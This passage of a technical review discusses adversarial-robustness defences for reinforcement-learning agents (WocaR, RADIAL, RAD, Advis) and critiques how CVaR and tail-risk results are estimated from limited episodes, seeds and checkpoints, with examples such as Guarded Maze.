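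On Hopper, WocaR trained for 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, while ATLA took 5.6 hours and 5 million steps. On Ant, WocaR used 25% fewer steps than SA but took almost as long, 8.7 hours compared with 8.9.

### Four Atari games and a perfect score

On Atari, Liang and colleagues combined WocaR with DQN. They left out ATLA and PA-ATLA, whose attackers take a lot of computation to train alongside DQN. The table again gives the average without disturbance and the lowest average under attack, with disturbances bounded by 3/255.

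| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 0 | 45,527 / 0 |
| SA | 21.0 / 18.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 1,245 / 489 | 44,638 / 4,214 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / 13.2 | 33.1 / 10.8 | 1,178 / 508 | 44,675 / 1,290 |
| WocaR | 21.0 / 19.7 | 31.2 / 12.3 | 1,220 / 754 | 44,156 / 8,239 |

WocaR again came first under attack in every game, but in RoadRunner even the most robust of the four agents lost 81% of its score. WocaR's training took about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA.

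Pong scores can't be used to measure how much performance an agent loses without an attack in exchange for this robustness. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points, so an agent that barely reaches each ball can get the same perfect score of 21 as one that reaches it early. All four agents scored 21 without an attack, and all three defended agents also did so under PGD, an attack that refines the error in the observation over several gradient steps.

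WocaR's average of 19.7 is 1.3 points below the maximum score of 21. Even if the whole shortfall came from the worst tenth of games, those games would average 21 − 1.3/0.1 = 8, so CVaR at 0.1 under that attack was at least 8 in the games tested. RoadRunner scores have no nearby ceiling, so the average gives no useful lower bound on CVaR there.

Liang and colleagues took these four games from earlier work on attacks. Dabney and colleagues tested IQN's risk-averse settings on six Atari games, none of which is among these four. Four games are also a small sample of the dozens in the ALE, especially since scores on one of them are already at the ceiling.

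### The regret-based defence

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, object that maximising the worst return can make an agent too cautious. They minimise regret instead, the difference between the agent's value without an attacker and with one. Because exact regret is impractical to optimise, they add up a simpler quantity,

$$\delta(z) = R(z,\pi(z)) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,\pi(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(z')\right],$$

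where z is the observed state and N(z) is the set of true states that could lie behind it. At each step, the agent compares the reward that its action would earn if the observation were correct with the lowest reward that the same action could earn in a nearby state.

Belaire and colleagues have several versions of the method. RAD-PPO builds on PPO, RAD-DRN resembles DQN, and RAD-CHT also trains against a series of increasingly capable attackers. RAD-DRN scored only 14 in Pong under attack, where WocaR scored 18.7. They attribute this low score to sparse rewards, because most steps in Pong earn nothing whatever the agent does, so the regret gives it little to learn from.

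In a driving task from the same study, how often attacks changed an agent's action was a poor guide to how much its score fell. Attacks changed RADIAL's action in only 5% of attempts, but its score fell from about 22 to 4.16. RAD-CHT still scored 20.1 even though attacks changed its action in 60% of attempts.

### Why the rankings change

On Hopper, Belaire and colleagues used the MAD attack with a bound of 0.15, twice the one that Liang and colleagues had used.

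| Agent on Hopper | Undisturbed | MAD attack, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | 2,741 | 970 |
| WocaR | 3,136 | 1,510 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 | 2,401 |
| RAD-PPO | 3,473 | 2,783 |
| RAD-CHT | 3,506 | 2,910 |

RADIAL did far better than WocaR here. In the 2022 tests, which used a smaller bound, WocaR scored 3,541 points under MAD and RADIAL scored 3,214. A defence trained for small errors can fail abruptly when errors are larger, so the larger bound may explain part of the reversal.

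It can't explain the results on HalfCheetah, where both studies used MAD with a bound of 0.15. RADIAL's return under attack was nearly the same in both, at 3,994 and 4,008, but WocaR's was 5,850 in its own paper and only 3,530 in the later one. WocaR's undisturbed return was also much lower in the later study, 3,993 compared with 6,032, so the two WocaR agents evidently differed before any attack began.

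The two studies' results differed even for random errors. Both report an undisturbed return of 6,289 for PA-ATLA on HalfCheetah. With random errors and the same nominal bound, Liang and colleagues measured 6,215, a loss of 1%, while Belaire and colleagues measured 3,414, a loss of 46%. The studies must have drawn, scaled or applied the errors differently, or tested different agents.

The ranking of methods also depends on the type of attack. In Belaire and colleagues' RoadRunner tests, WocaR narrowly beat RADIAL, by 25,570 to 23,119, under an attack that shifts the image up or down by several pixels. Under PGD with a bound of 5/255, RADIAL won by 24,300 to 12,750. On Atari, they let attackers interfere only at every fifth step, to reduce critical failures that they considered unhelpful for evaluation. This makes it easier to tell the methods apart, but it removes some of the failures that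 matter most for studying disasters.

RAD-PPO and RAD-CHT also faced weaker attacks on the robots than WocaR did. Their MuJoCo results cover MAD and PGD but not SA-RL or PA-AD. In the 2022 tests, RADIAL's return on Hopper was 3,214 under MAD and 1,439 under PA-AD, so a policy that scores well under MAD may still do poorly against a trained attacker.

### New defences and a large retest

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) that an agent can be robust without losing any return when its observations are undisturbed. If the best action is the same for the true observation and every allowed disturbed version of it, the ordinary optimal policy still chooses that action. They argue that exceptions are negligible in complex tasks. On their account, ordinary agents are fragile because training reduces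 their average error, while an attacker seeks out the observations where the error is largest.

Their proof assumes a finite set of actions, as in Atari, but a robot's torques vary continuously, and the best torque usually shifts slightly with each joint angle. The valley example is also an exception, because the right step on a narrow bridge depends on exactly where the agent is standing.

Nakanishi and colleagues found a way to use attackers without extra practice in the simulator. They derive the attacker from the agent's own critic and charge it a penalty when its errors depart from a chosen distribution, such as evenly spread random noise. With a large penalty the attacker resembles ordinary sensor noise, and with a small one it approaches the worst case. Their framework allows a whole family of penalties. For one member, a weight c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the attacked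 value of a state is

$$-c \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-Q/c)\right],$$

where the average is over the random errors and I leave out SAC's bonus for unpredictability. This is the entropic risk measure with β = 1/c, reapplied at every step. In this special case, robustness to an attacker and risk aversion about sensor noise are the same thing.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran the most thorough retest of the older defences in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They rewrote the defences in one software library, gave every method the same small network and 2 million training steps, and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary recorded episodes. For example, if observation errors could make each of ten good actions 10% less likely, an episode with those actions would keep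 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its weight.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

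WocaR, the winner in 2022, had the lowest attacked return on all three robots. It also had the highest undisturbed return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, roughly as one would expect from an agent with hardly any defence. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the new implementation, which used a network without memory, unlike the original. Andam and colleagues also removed the SA penalty from methods that had borrowed it, but didn't make clear whether WocaR kept its weighted version.

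According to Andam and colleagues, WocaR's published code omits the state weights w(s), and it computes the set of possible actions with a bound of 0.01 on every robot, although the attacks on HalfCheetah used 0.15. They also found an error in the SA code that later projects inherited. If Liang and colleagues used the published code for their experiments, they tested a somewhat different method from the one they describe.

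The number of attackers matters because the best settings for an attacker differ from one defence to another. Andam and colleagues tried 432 configurations of PA-AD against six defences and found that the strongest 5% against each defence had little overlap. An attacker tuned against one agent may therefore make another look robust. Their own ranking also needs some caution, because Advis is their method and they chose every method's final settings using the same attackers that produced the reported scores.

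### Attacked return, proven bound and CVaR

All of these scores are averages under the strongest attack that researchers happened to try. Let J\* be the average return under the strongest attack that the bound allows. Apart from sampling error,

$$\text{proven lower bound} \;\le\; J^* \;\le\; \text{lowest average return in tests}.$$

Testing more attackers can only lower the upper bound on J\*, and the tests don't measure how far below it J\* lies. WocaR's Hopper agent from 2022 scored 3,541 points under the MAD attack, 3,277 under Robust SARSA and 2,390 under SA-RL. If Liang and colleagues had tested only MAD, they would have reported a loss of 2% instead of 34%.

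WocaR's trained critic doesn't give a guaranteed lower bound on the return under attack. The bound is guaranteed only for the exact solution of the critic's equation, which a trained network approximates, and gradient descent may miss the most harmful torque. Liang and colleagues show that the critic's estimates rise and fall with the attacked return, but the two are on different scales, so an estimate can't be read as a score.

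Some methods prove that no allowed error can change the agent's action at a given step. But if such a proof covers 99% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, ten steps are still open to attack, and one may be enough to cause a fall. After a successful attack, the agent may also be in states that the original calculation didn't cover. Liang and colleagues add that these proofs don't apply to continuous torques.

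Even a proof that attacks cannot lower a policy's average return would not establish its CVaR under ordinary chance. A robot that ignores its observations and repeats a fixed sequence of torques might return 3,000 in 95% of episodes and zero in the rest, when an uneven start makes it fall at once. False observations cannot affect it, so its average return, its average return under attack and its proven lower bound are all 2,850, but its CVaR at 0.05 is zero.

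A good CVaR on undisturbed returns is an equally poor guide to performance under attack. In Liang and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, the PPO agent's undisturbed returns had a standard deviation of only 98 points. If they were roughly normal, its CVaR at 0.1 was about 6,950, compared with about 5,910 for WocaR. Under attack, however, PPO had the lowest return of the six agents and WocaR had the highest.

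Andam and colleagues report a CVaR, but they average over the worst fraction of attackers instead of the worst fraction of episodes. Its value therefore depends on which attackers they included, so adding a thousand weak ones would raise it without any change in the agent. Each attacker's score is also an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which discards the lowest quarter. An agent that fell in a fifth of its episodes under some attack could get the same score as one that never fell.

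The random errors in the 2022 tests are the closest to ordinary chance. Under these errors on HalfCheetah, PPO averaged 5,486 with a standard deviation of 1,378, and WocaR averaged 5,969 with a standard deviation of 149. By the same rough calculation, CVaR at 0.1 was about 3,070 for PPO and 5,710 for WocaR, so WocaR's training probably protected the lower tail against noisy sensors. PA-ATLA's CVaR was about 5,610, too close to WocaR's to separate the two with 50 episodes each.

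## How many episodes and training runs a tail estimate needs

Fifty episodes per agent were too few to tell WocaR's lower tail from PA-ATLA's, and many published CVaR scores are based on fewer. More test episodes only improve the estimate for an agent that has already been trained. A training run can also fail and produce a robot that never learns to walk, and estimating how often that happens requires more training runs.

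### Failed training and failures after training

Suppose a researcher trains ten Hoppers with each of two algorithms and tests each Hopper on 100 episodes. Under algorithm A, nine Hoppers get a return of 3,000 in every episode, while the tenth never learned to stand and always gets about zero. Under algorithm B, every Hopper gets 3,000 in 90 episodes and about zero in the other ten, because it falls at once. If the researcher pools the 1,000 episodes for each algorithm, both algorithms have 100 returns of about zero and therefore a CVaR at 0.1 of about zero.

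Computing CVaR for each Hopper and then averaging gives 2,700 for A and zero for B. Computing CVaR across the ten Hoppers' mean returns reverses those scores. An engineer who trains in simulation can discard A's one bad Hopper, but all of B's will eventually fall. If training has to happen on a real robot, A's failed run may be the worse problem.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, keep these risks apart. They measure both the spread and the lower tail of three things:

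| What varies | Spread | Lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| Score over time within a training run | IQR of the changes in score | CVaR of the changes in score, and CVaR of drawdown |
| Score across training runs | IQR | CVaR of the final scores |
| Score across rollouts of one trained policy | IQR | CVaR |

The interquartile range (IQR) is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It ignores both tails, which is why CVaR is added. A rollout is one test of a policy that has stopped learning. Drawdown is the drop from the best score so far. If an agent scores 100, 300, 250, 200, 150 and 400 in successive evaluations, no single drop exceeds 50, but the drawdown reaches 150. Drawdown therefore detects an agent that gradually forgets what it has learned.

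### Reliability and median score

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to five algorithms on MuJoCo tasks. They mention seven tasks but name six, including Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task, for two million steps each time, and tested each final policy on 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps.

SAC and TD3 had the best median scores during training, and their scores were similar. SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training, so an engineer choosing by median score alone would have missed the difference in reliability. After training, both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures.

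That last result is possible even if their worst episodes were no worse than those of the other algorithms. Chan and colleagues divide the measures taken after training by the agent's median performance, because spread tends to grow with the score. Suppose one robot has a median of 9,000 and a CVaR of 6,000, while another has a median of 300 and a CVaR of 270. The ratios are 0.67 and 0.90, so the second robot counts as more reliable, although the first scores more than 20 times as much even in its bad episodes. They then convert the results for each task to ranks and average the ranks across tasks, which discards the size of the differences.

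The Atari comparison used training runs released by the Dopamine project, five on each of 60 games. The agents were DQN, IQN, a simplified Rainbow, and C51, an early agent with a distributional critic. Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Risk-averse action choice can't explain IQN's better reliability, because the standard IQN agent chooses actions by the mean of its predicted distribution.

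Five runs give little information about how often training fails in any single game. With five final scores, CVaR at any level up to 0.2 is the worst score. If training fails 10% of the time, the probability that all five runs succeed is 59%, compared with 4% for the 30 runs on MuJoCo. Averaging ranks over 60 games makes the overall comparison steadier, but a failure specific to one game could easily go unnoticed.

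The Atari tests after training also ran for a fixed 125,000 steps instead of a fixed number of games, so there are fewer episodes for estimating an agent's tail when the agent survives longer. At four frames per step, a 30-minute game takes 27,000 steps, and a test would contain fewer than five such games.

### CVaR from the worst two of twenty episodes

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, tested 1R2R on Hopper and Walker2d with a random force pushing the robots forwards or backwards. They also call these tasks Stochastic MuJoCo, although the tasks have no random penalties. The force changes by up to a tenth of its maximum at each step, and the maximum is 2.5 or 5 newtons for Hopper and 7 or 12 newtons for Walker2d.

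The evaluation used 20 episodes at each of the last ten training iterations. CVaR at 0.1 was the mean of the two worst returns out of 20, averaged over the ten iterations and then over five seeds. Each published score therefore uses 1,000 episodes in total, but it is an average of 50 CVaR estimates that each use only 20.

An estimate of this kind is too high on average. In the formula with the target b, CVaR is the maximum over all targets. When we estimate it from a sample, we pick the target that suits that sample best, which inflates the result. The table gives the size of the error for a Hopper that either returns 3,000 or falls at once and returns zero.

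| Episodes with a fall | True CVaR at 0.1 | Average estimate, 20 episodes | Average estimate, 100 episodes | Chance of no fall in 20 episodes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2,700 | 2,702 | 2,700 | 82% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 1,642 | 1,505 | 36% |
| 10% | 0 | 770 | 356 | 12% |

Averaging over evaluations and seeds reduces the score's variance but not this bias. The bias is largest when the failure rate is close to the CVaR level, so it distorts comparisons between agents. The true CVaR of a Hopper that falls in 5% of episodes is 1,500 points higher than that of one that falls in 10%, but estimates from 20 episodes differ by only 872 points on average. Pooling the 200 episodes from one seed and averaging the worst 20 would reduce the bias, but it would treat ten successive versions of the policy as one agent.

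For their HIV treatment and currency trading tasks, Rigter and colleagues used 200 episodes per evaluation and averaged the worst 20. Their HIV results also show how failed training can be mistaken for a risky agent. When they removed risk aversion from 1R2R, the mean CVaR across seeds dropped from 53.9 to 41.2 and the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 21.9, which they attribute to unstable training in some runs. Four seeds scoring about 51 and a fifth scoring about zero would give roughly these figures. In that case, most of the apparent benefit of risk aversion on this task came from preventing a failed run, and only a few points came from more cautious treatment.

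### Choosing the best checkpoint and settings

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested O-RAAC on 20 episodes at regular intervals during training. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the best CVaR, then evaluated it on 100 episodes, with five seeds.

The separate evaluation matters because the score used to select a checkpoint can be far too high. If 100 checkpoints each fall in 5% of episodes, and so have a true CVaR of 1,500, about 36 of them will get through 20 episodes without a fall and appear to have a CVaR of 3,000. The best score from this round would therefore be twice the true value. Fresh episodes correct this error because a checkpoint's luck in one test doesn't carry over to the next. But the selection is still unreliable, since a checkpoint that falls in 10% of episodes has a 12% chance of getting through 20 without a fall.

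Choosing a checkpoint by CVaR is also a mild form of risk aversion. The paper apparently applies this rule to all the algorithms. If so, it made the risk-neutral algorithms somewhat more cautious and probably narrowed O-RAAC's lead in CVaR. The rule is also odd for offline learning, because the researcher has to run every checkpoint in the simulator to find the best one.

For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for the CVaR version of 1R2R and used the one that scored best in the simulator, though they didn't pick the best checkpoint. They also tried six combinations for CODAC, four for RAMBO (a risk-neutral model-based method) and two for O-RAAC, but kept the settings fixed for IQL and TD3BC on the locomotion tasks.

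An algorithm tuned over more settings is more likely to get a high score by chance. The standard deviation across seeds for 1R2R on these tasks was typically about 10 points, so a mean over five seeds has a standard error of about 4.5. If six settings were equally good, the best of their six means would exceed the true value by 5.7 points on average, while the best of two would exceed it by 2.5. The published scores would include this bias if they came from the same runs used to choose the settings. Retraining the chosen version with new seeds would remove it.

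Using the last checkpoint avoids selection, but it adds noise if the policy keeps changing. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the return of a typical DQN run varied over its last 20 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 5.1 to 21.0 points, depending on the task and the version of DQN. For the paper's own algorithm, the standard deviation was at most 0.6. Averaging over the last few checkpoints smooths these swings, but an engineer who deploys a single checkpoint still faces them.

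### Failures that never appear in the test

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 36% for 20 episodes when p is 5%, and 37% for 100 episodes when p is 1%. If the sample contains no failures, no way of averaging its worst returns can account for them.

We can turn this around to ask what a clean test rules out. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence:

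| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Running that many is practical in a fast simulator but usually not on a real robot, where the bound would also hold only for the conditions of the test.

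The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If five runs all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that training fails is still 45%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* used 50 seeds, which allows a much tighter bound. When none of the 50 runs reached a certain stage of the task, the paper reported an interval of 0 to 7.1% for the probability of reaching it. This is a two-sided Wilson interval, and its upper limit is slightly higher than the 6% given by the rule of 3/n.

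A rare disaster can also have too little effect on CVaR to notice. Suppose that a disaster lowers the score by 1,000 points in one episode in 1,000. These episodes make up 1% of the worst tenth, so they lower CVaR at 0.1 by about 10 points. In a test of 100 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster occurs and the estimate doesn't change. Otherwise, one of the ten tail episodes is usually a disaster, and the estimate drops by about 100 points rather than 10.

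Ordinary variation can also hide the change. If the other returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, CVaR at 0.1 from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 19 points. A stricter level would give the disaster far more weight. CVaR at 0.001 drops by about 660 points, from roughly 340 below the ordinary mean to 1,000 below it. But at that level, a tail of ten episodes requires running 10,000. For a rare disaster, it is often clearer to report separately the failure rate, an upper bound on that rate, and how much return a failure loses.

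### Extrapolating with extreme-value theory

Statisticians who estimate floods worse than any on record fit a curve to the largest floods observed and extend it. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, apply this idea to a distributional critic. They flip the sign of the rewards, so that disasters become large losses. For losses that exceed a high threshold, they model the excess x with the generalised Pareto distribution that Cho and Xu used for policy updates:

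$$P(\text{excess} \le x) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is.

They turn to this model because a critic that learns each quantile separately has little data in the tail. With N samples, the standard error of the estimated quantile at level τ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N}},$$

where f is the probability density at that quantile. Halving the density doubles the error, and rare outcomes have a low density almost by definition.

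Somavaji NS and colleagues' algorithm, EVAC, splits the predicted distribution at a quantile η. To build a training target, it draws from the critic's ordinary prediction with probability η. Otherwise it draws an excess from the Pareto curve and adds it to the threshold. A separate step fits ξ and σ for each state and action by maximum likelihood. The researchers give a proof that this reduces the variance of the quantile estimates, and they report that EVAC outperformed other risk-averse algorithms on a range of benchmarks.

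The approach relies on a theorem that the extremes of independent draws from a single distribution must settle into one of three standard shapes. As the threshold rises, the excesses over it then approach the Pareto curve. In practice the threshold has to be high enough for the theorem to apply and low enough to leave some data above it.

The extended curve is also very sensitive to ξ. Suppose that 5% of episodes exceed the threshold and σ is 100. One episode in 10,000 should then exceed the threshold by more than 356 points if ξ is −0.2, 621 if it is zero, and 1,233 if it is 0.2. With 1,000 episodes, 50 exceed the threshold. If the true ξ is zero, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.14, so the same data are compatible with all three predictions.

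A more basic problem is that EVAC fits the curve to samples from the tail that its critic predicts. If the training data contain no disasters, the curve only extrapolates from ordinary variation. For example, a Hopper might return between 2,900 and 3,100 in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but break a joint and return zero in the other one. The lowest ordinary returns would contain no information about the risk of a broken joint. Extreme-value theory works best when the worst events are larger versions of milder ones, as with floods.

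Somavaji NS and colleagues motivate their method with a 50-step episode in which each step has a 0.5%, 1% or 5% chance of a 100-point penalty. Even at the lowest rate, 22% of episodes contain at least one penalty, so the penalties would readily show up in CVaR at 0.1. At that rate, 99% of episodes in a 1,000-step locomotion task would contain one. A gain on tasks like these would usefully show that the critic estimates a thin tail better, but it wouldn't test extrapolation to a disaster missing from the data. The total in the example also changes in jumps of 100 points, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover such a distribution. Discounting and varied ordinary rewards would smooth the jumps.

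### Seeds, intervals and raw returns

To decide how many training runs a comparison needs, researchers can use a standard formula, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies to the training of language models:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of seeds needed per algorithm is about n = 15.7(σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. If CVaR scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 63 seeds per algorithm. With five seeds, the smallest gain that can be detected reliably is about 18 points, and the formula understates this threshold when there are so few seeds.

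Many tables give the mean plus or minus the standard deviation, which measures how much runs differ, not how precisely we know the mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for this reason, and computes their half-width as 1.96 standard deviations divided by √n. With few seeds, it is safer to replace 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field. For five seeds that value is 2.78, so using 1.96 makes the interval 29% too narrow.

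Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how intervals shrink as seeds are added to a set of robot safety tasks. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they chose ten, with 128 test episodes for each final policy. This is a reasonable standard for estimating averages but still too few episodes for tails, because a failure that occurs in 1% of episodes has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128.

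Scores are often skewed, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests bootstrap intervals, which are found by recomputing the result on many random resamples of the data. All episodes from one seed share a policy, so the resampling has to take into account which seed each episode came from. If differences between seeds make up a tenth of the variance in returns, 1,000 episodes from five seeds estimate the mean about as precisely as 48 independent episodes. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, therefore resamples the seeds first and then the results within each seed. It used only three seeds and acknowledges that its intervals are approximate.

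A bootstrap only resamples the observed episodes, though. If none of 100 episodes contains a fall, no resample will either, and the interval for CVaR will be narrow and wrong. The 3/n bound is a better guide in that case.

Comparing many algorithms on many tasks also produces apparent gains by chance. The 1R2R locomotion tests used 12 datasets, and at a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false gain in 12 independent comparisons is 46%. False gains can appear even more often when only averages are compared. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that with five runs per task on a set of short Atari experiments, comparing averages made a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. They proposed using the interquartile mean, which gives steadier rankings but leaves out the failed runs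 that must be counted when measuring tail risk.

Publishing the returns themselves would avoid much of this. Rigter and colleagues plot histograms for their HIV and currency tasks, and the currency plot shows that RAMBO has a high average return but a long tail of poor ones. But they pool the seeds, so a reader can't tell which episodes came from which training run. A file of 1,000 returns labelled by seed is only a few kilobytes. Anyone could use it to compute CVaR at any level, count the disasters, and check whether they all came from one failed run.

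## Tasks with hazards built in

When researchers add penalties, noise or extra weight to MuJoCo tasks, it is often unclear whether a cautious agent should behave differently from a risk-neutral one. Designers of hazardous tasks can build in this difference by making the route with the best average return dangerous. A few of these tasks also record harm separately from reward.

### A shortcut past a guard

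In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) built the Guarded Maze with a hazard on its short route. The agent starts at a random point in one quarter of an eight-by-eight maze and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to a total of 32, and random noise slightly shifts every move. The short route crosses a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes. If the agent meets the guard, it loses a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent can't see in advance whether the guard is there.

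The guard deducts an average of 6.4 points per episode, which is less than the agent would lose to the extra steps on the long route. A risk-neutral agent should therefore take the shortcut. But in the worst 5% of episodes the guard's penalty is at least 44 points and averages 76, so the long route scores much better on CVaR at 0.05.

| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
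| QR-DQN, risk-neutral | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR used only after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR used in training and testing | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, had an average return 2 points lower and a CVaR 56 points higher than the risk-neutral policy gradient. Few results on altered MuJoCo tasks show such a clear trade-off. Average return and CVaR also conflict over a much wider range here than in the penalised HalfCheetah, where they conflicted only within a narrow range of speeds. If we ignore the spread of returns on the long route, that route has the better CVaR at every level below about 0.76.

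The table also shows that CVaR alone can make a failure to reach the target look like successful risk aversion. The CVaR policy gradient beat its risk-neutral counterpart by 31 points on this measure, but its −32 is the return of an agent that learned to avoid the guard and never reaches the target.

QR-DQN failed in the same way when it used CVaR in both training and testing, which is essentially the IQN rule. Lim and Malik's objection to that rule can't explain the failure, because the long route also has the better CVaR when the agent considers only future returns. Greenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to blindness to success, the neglect of good episodes discussed earlier. In the policy-gradient runs, up to half of the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long route, but none of them fell in the worst 5% that the algorithm learned from. Larger batches don't help, because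 they make it less likely that a good episode will fall in the worst 5% by chance.

### Soft risk and harder conditions

CeSoR changes both the episodes that the agent learns from and the conditions it meets. The first change, soft risk, starts training at a risk level of 1, which is risk-neutral, and lowers it gradually. At update m out of M, the level is

$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\right),$$

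where ρ is the share of training that the descent takes. In the maze M is 250 and ρ is 0.8, so the level is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200. Early on, the agent therefore learns from nearly all of its episodes, including those that reach the target.

The second change uses the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events. After each batch, the sampler shifts the simulator's settings towards the conditions that occurred in the worst episodes. In the maze, it controls the guard's probability and average fee. It uses no information about what these numbers mean, only the observed link between high values and low returns. A fifth of each batch still uses the original settings, so that the agent keeps encountering ordinary conditions.

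To correct for this oversampling, CeSoR weights each episode by the probability of its conditions under the original settings divided by their probability under the new ones. Suppose the sampler raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.6. If we ignore the size of the fee, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/3 and one without gets 2.

Neither change was enough by itself. With only the sampler, the agent failed like the ordinary CVaR policy gradient. When it used only soft risk, it learned the shortcut while it was still nearly risk-neutral, and by the time the risk level had dropped, it no longer tried the long route.

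It is less clear why the combination works. Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with keeping the agent cautious while the soft risk level is high, but with exact weights, oversampling makes the update less noisy without changing its average, so it shouldn't make the objective more cautious. They also clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability, which may explain the effect. If the sampler made a one-in-500 event happen one time in 20, the correct weight would be 1/25, and clipping would count the event five times too heavily. A run without clipping would test this explanation.

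The method also requires control over the simulator's randomness. Luo and Delage gave this as their reason for leaving it out of their comparison. Greenberg and colleagues point out that such control is also possible outside simulation, since a company collecting driving data can send its cars out at the most dangerous hours. But someone has to choose which conditions the sampler can vary. If it controls only the time of day, it can't make a rare mechanical fault more common at any given hour.

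### A braking car and a surge of requests

In the Driving Game, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. The leading car picks a random action every 1.5 seconds, and each pick has a 0.2% chance of being an emergency brake, so about 3.9% of episodes contain at least one. The agent sees the leader's position and speed with a 0.7-second delay, so it can't follow closely and rely on reacting in time.

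Greenberg and colleagues trained for CVaR at the 0.01 level. Their method, CeSoR, had a 28% lower cost in the worst 1% of episodes than the baselines. It kept a larger distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. The ordinary CVaR policy gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR.

These behavioural details matter because the cost combines collisions with smaller faults, such as leaving the lane or falling too far behind, so a lower CVaR alone could have come from fewer of the smaller faults. Collisions are also mild in this simulator, where the two cars can overlap and each time step of overlap adds 5 points to the cost.

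Their third task has the rarest hazard. The agent rents servers to handle user requests over an hour, and in about one of every 72 episodes, a sudden event doubles the rate of requests. The cost combines server rental with users' waiting time. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's, while its average cost was only 7% higher. CeSoR normally kept five servers running, while the risk-neutral agent kept four, and it added more when requests surged.

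The ordinary CVaR policy gradient ran eight servers all the time. Based on the published percentages, its average cost was about 60% higher than the risk-neutral agent's, while its cost in the worst 1% was about a third lower. CeSoR did better on both measures, so this task can distinguish an agent that takes useful precautions from one that is cautious all the time.

For all three tasks, Greenberg and colleagues trained on 400 episodes per update and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They computed the confidence intervals on their learning curves by resampling episodes, so the intervals leave out differences between training runs. The maze results differ by more than episode noise could produce, but they don't show how often a new training run of CeSoR would find the long route.

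### HIV treatment with uncertain drugs

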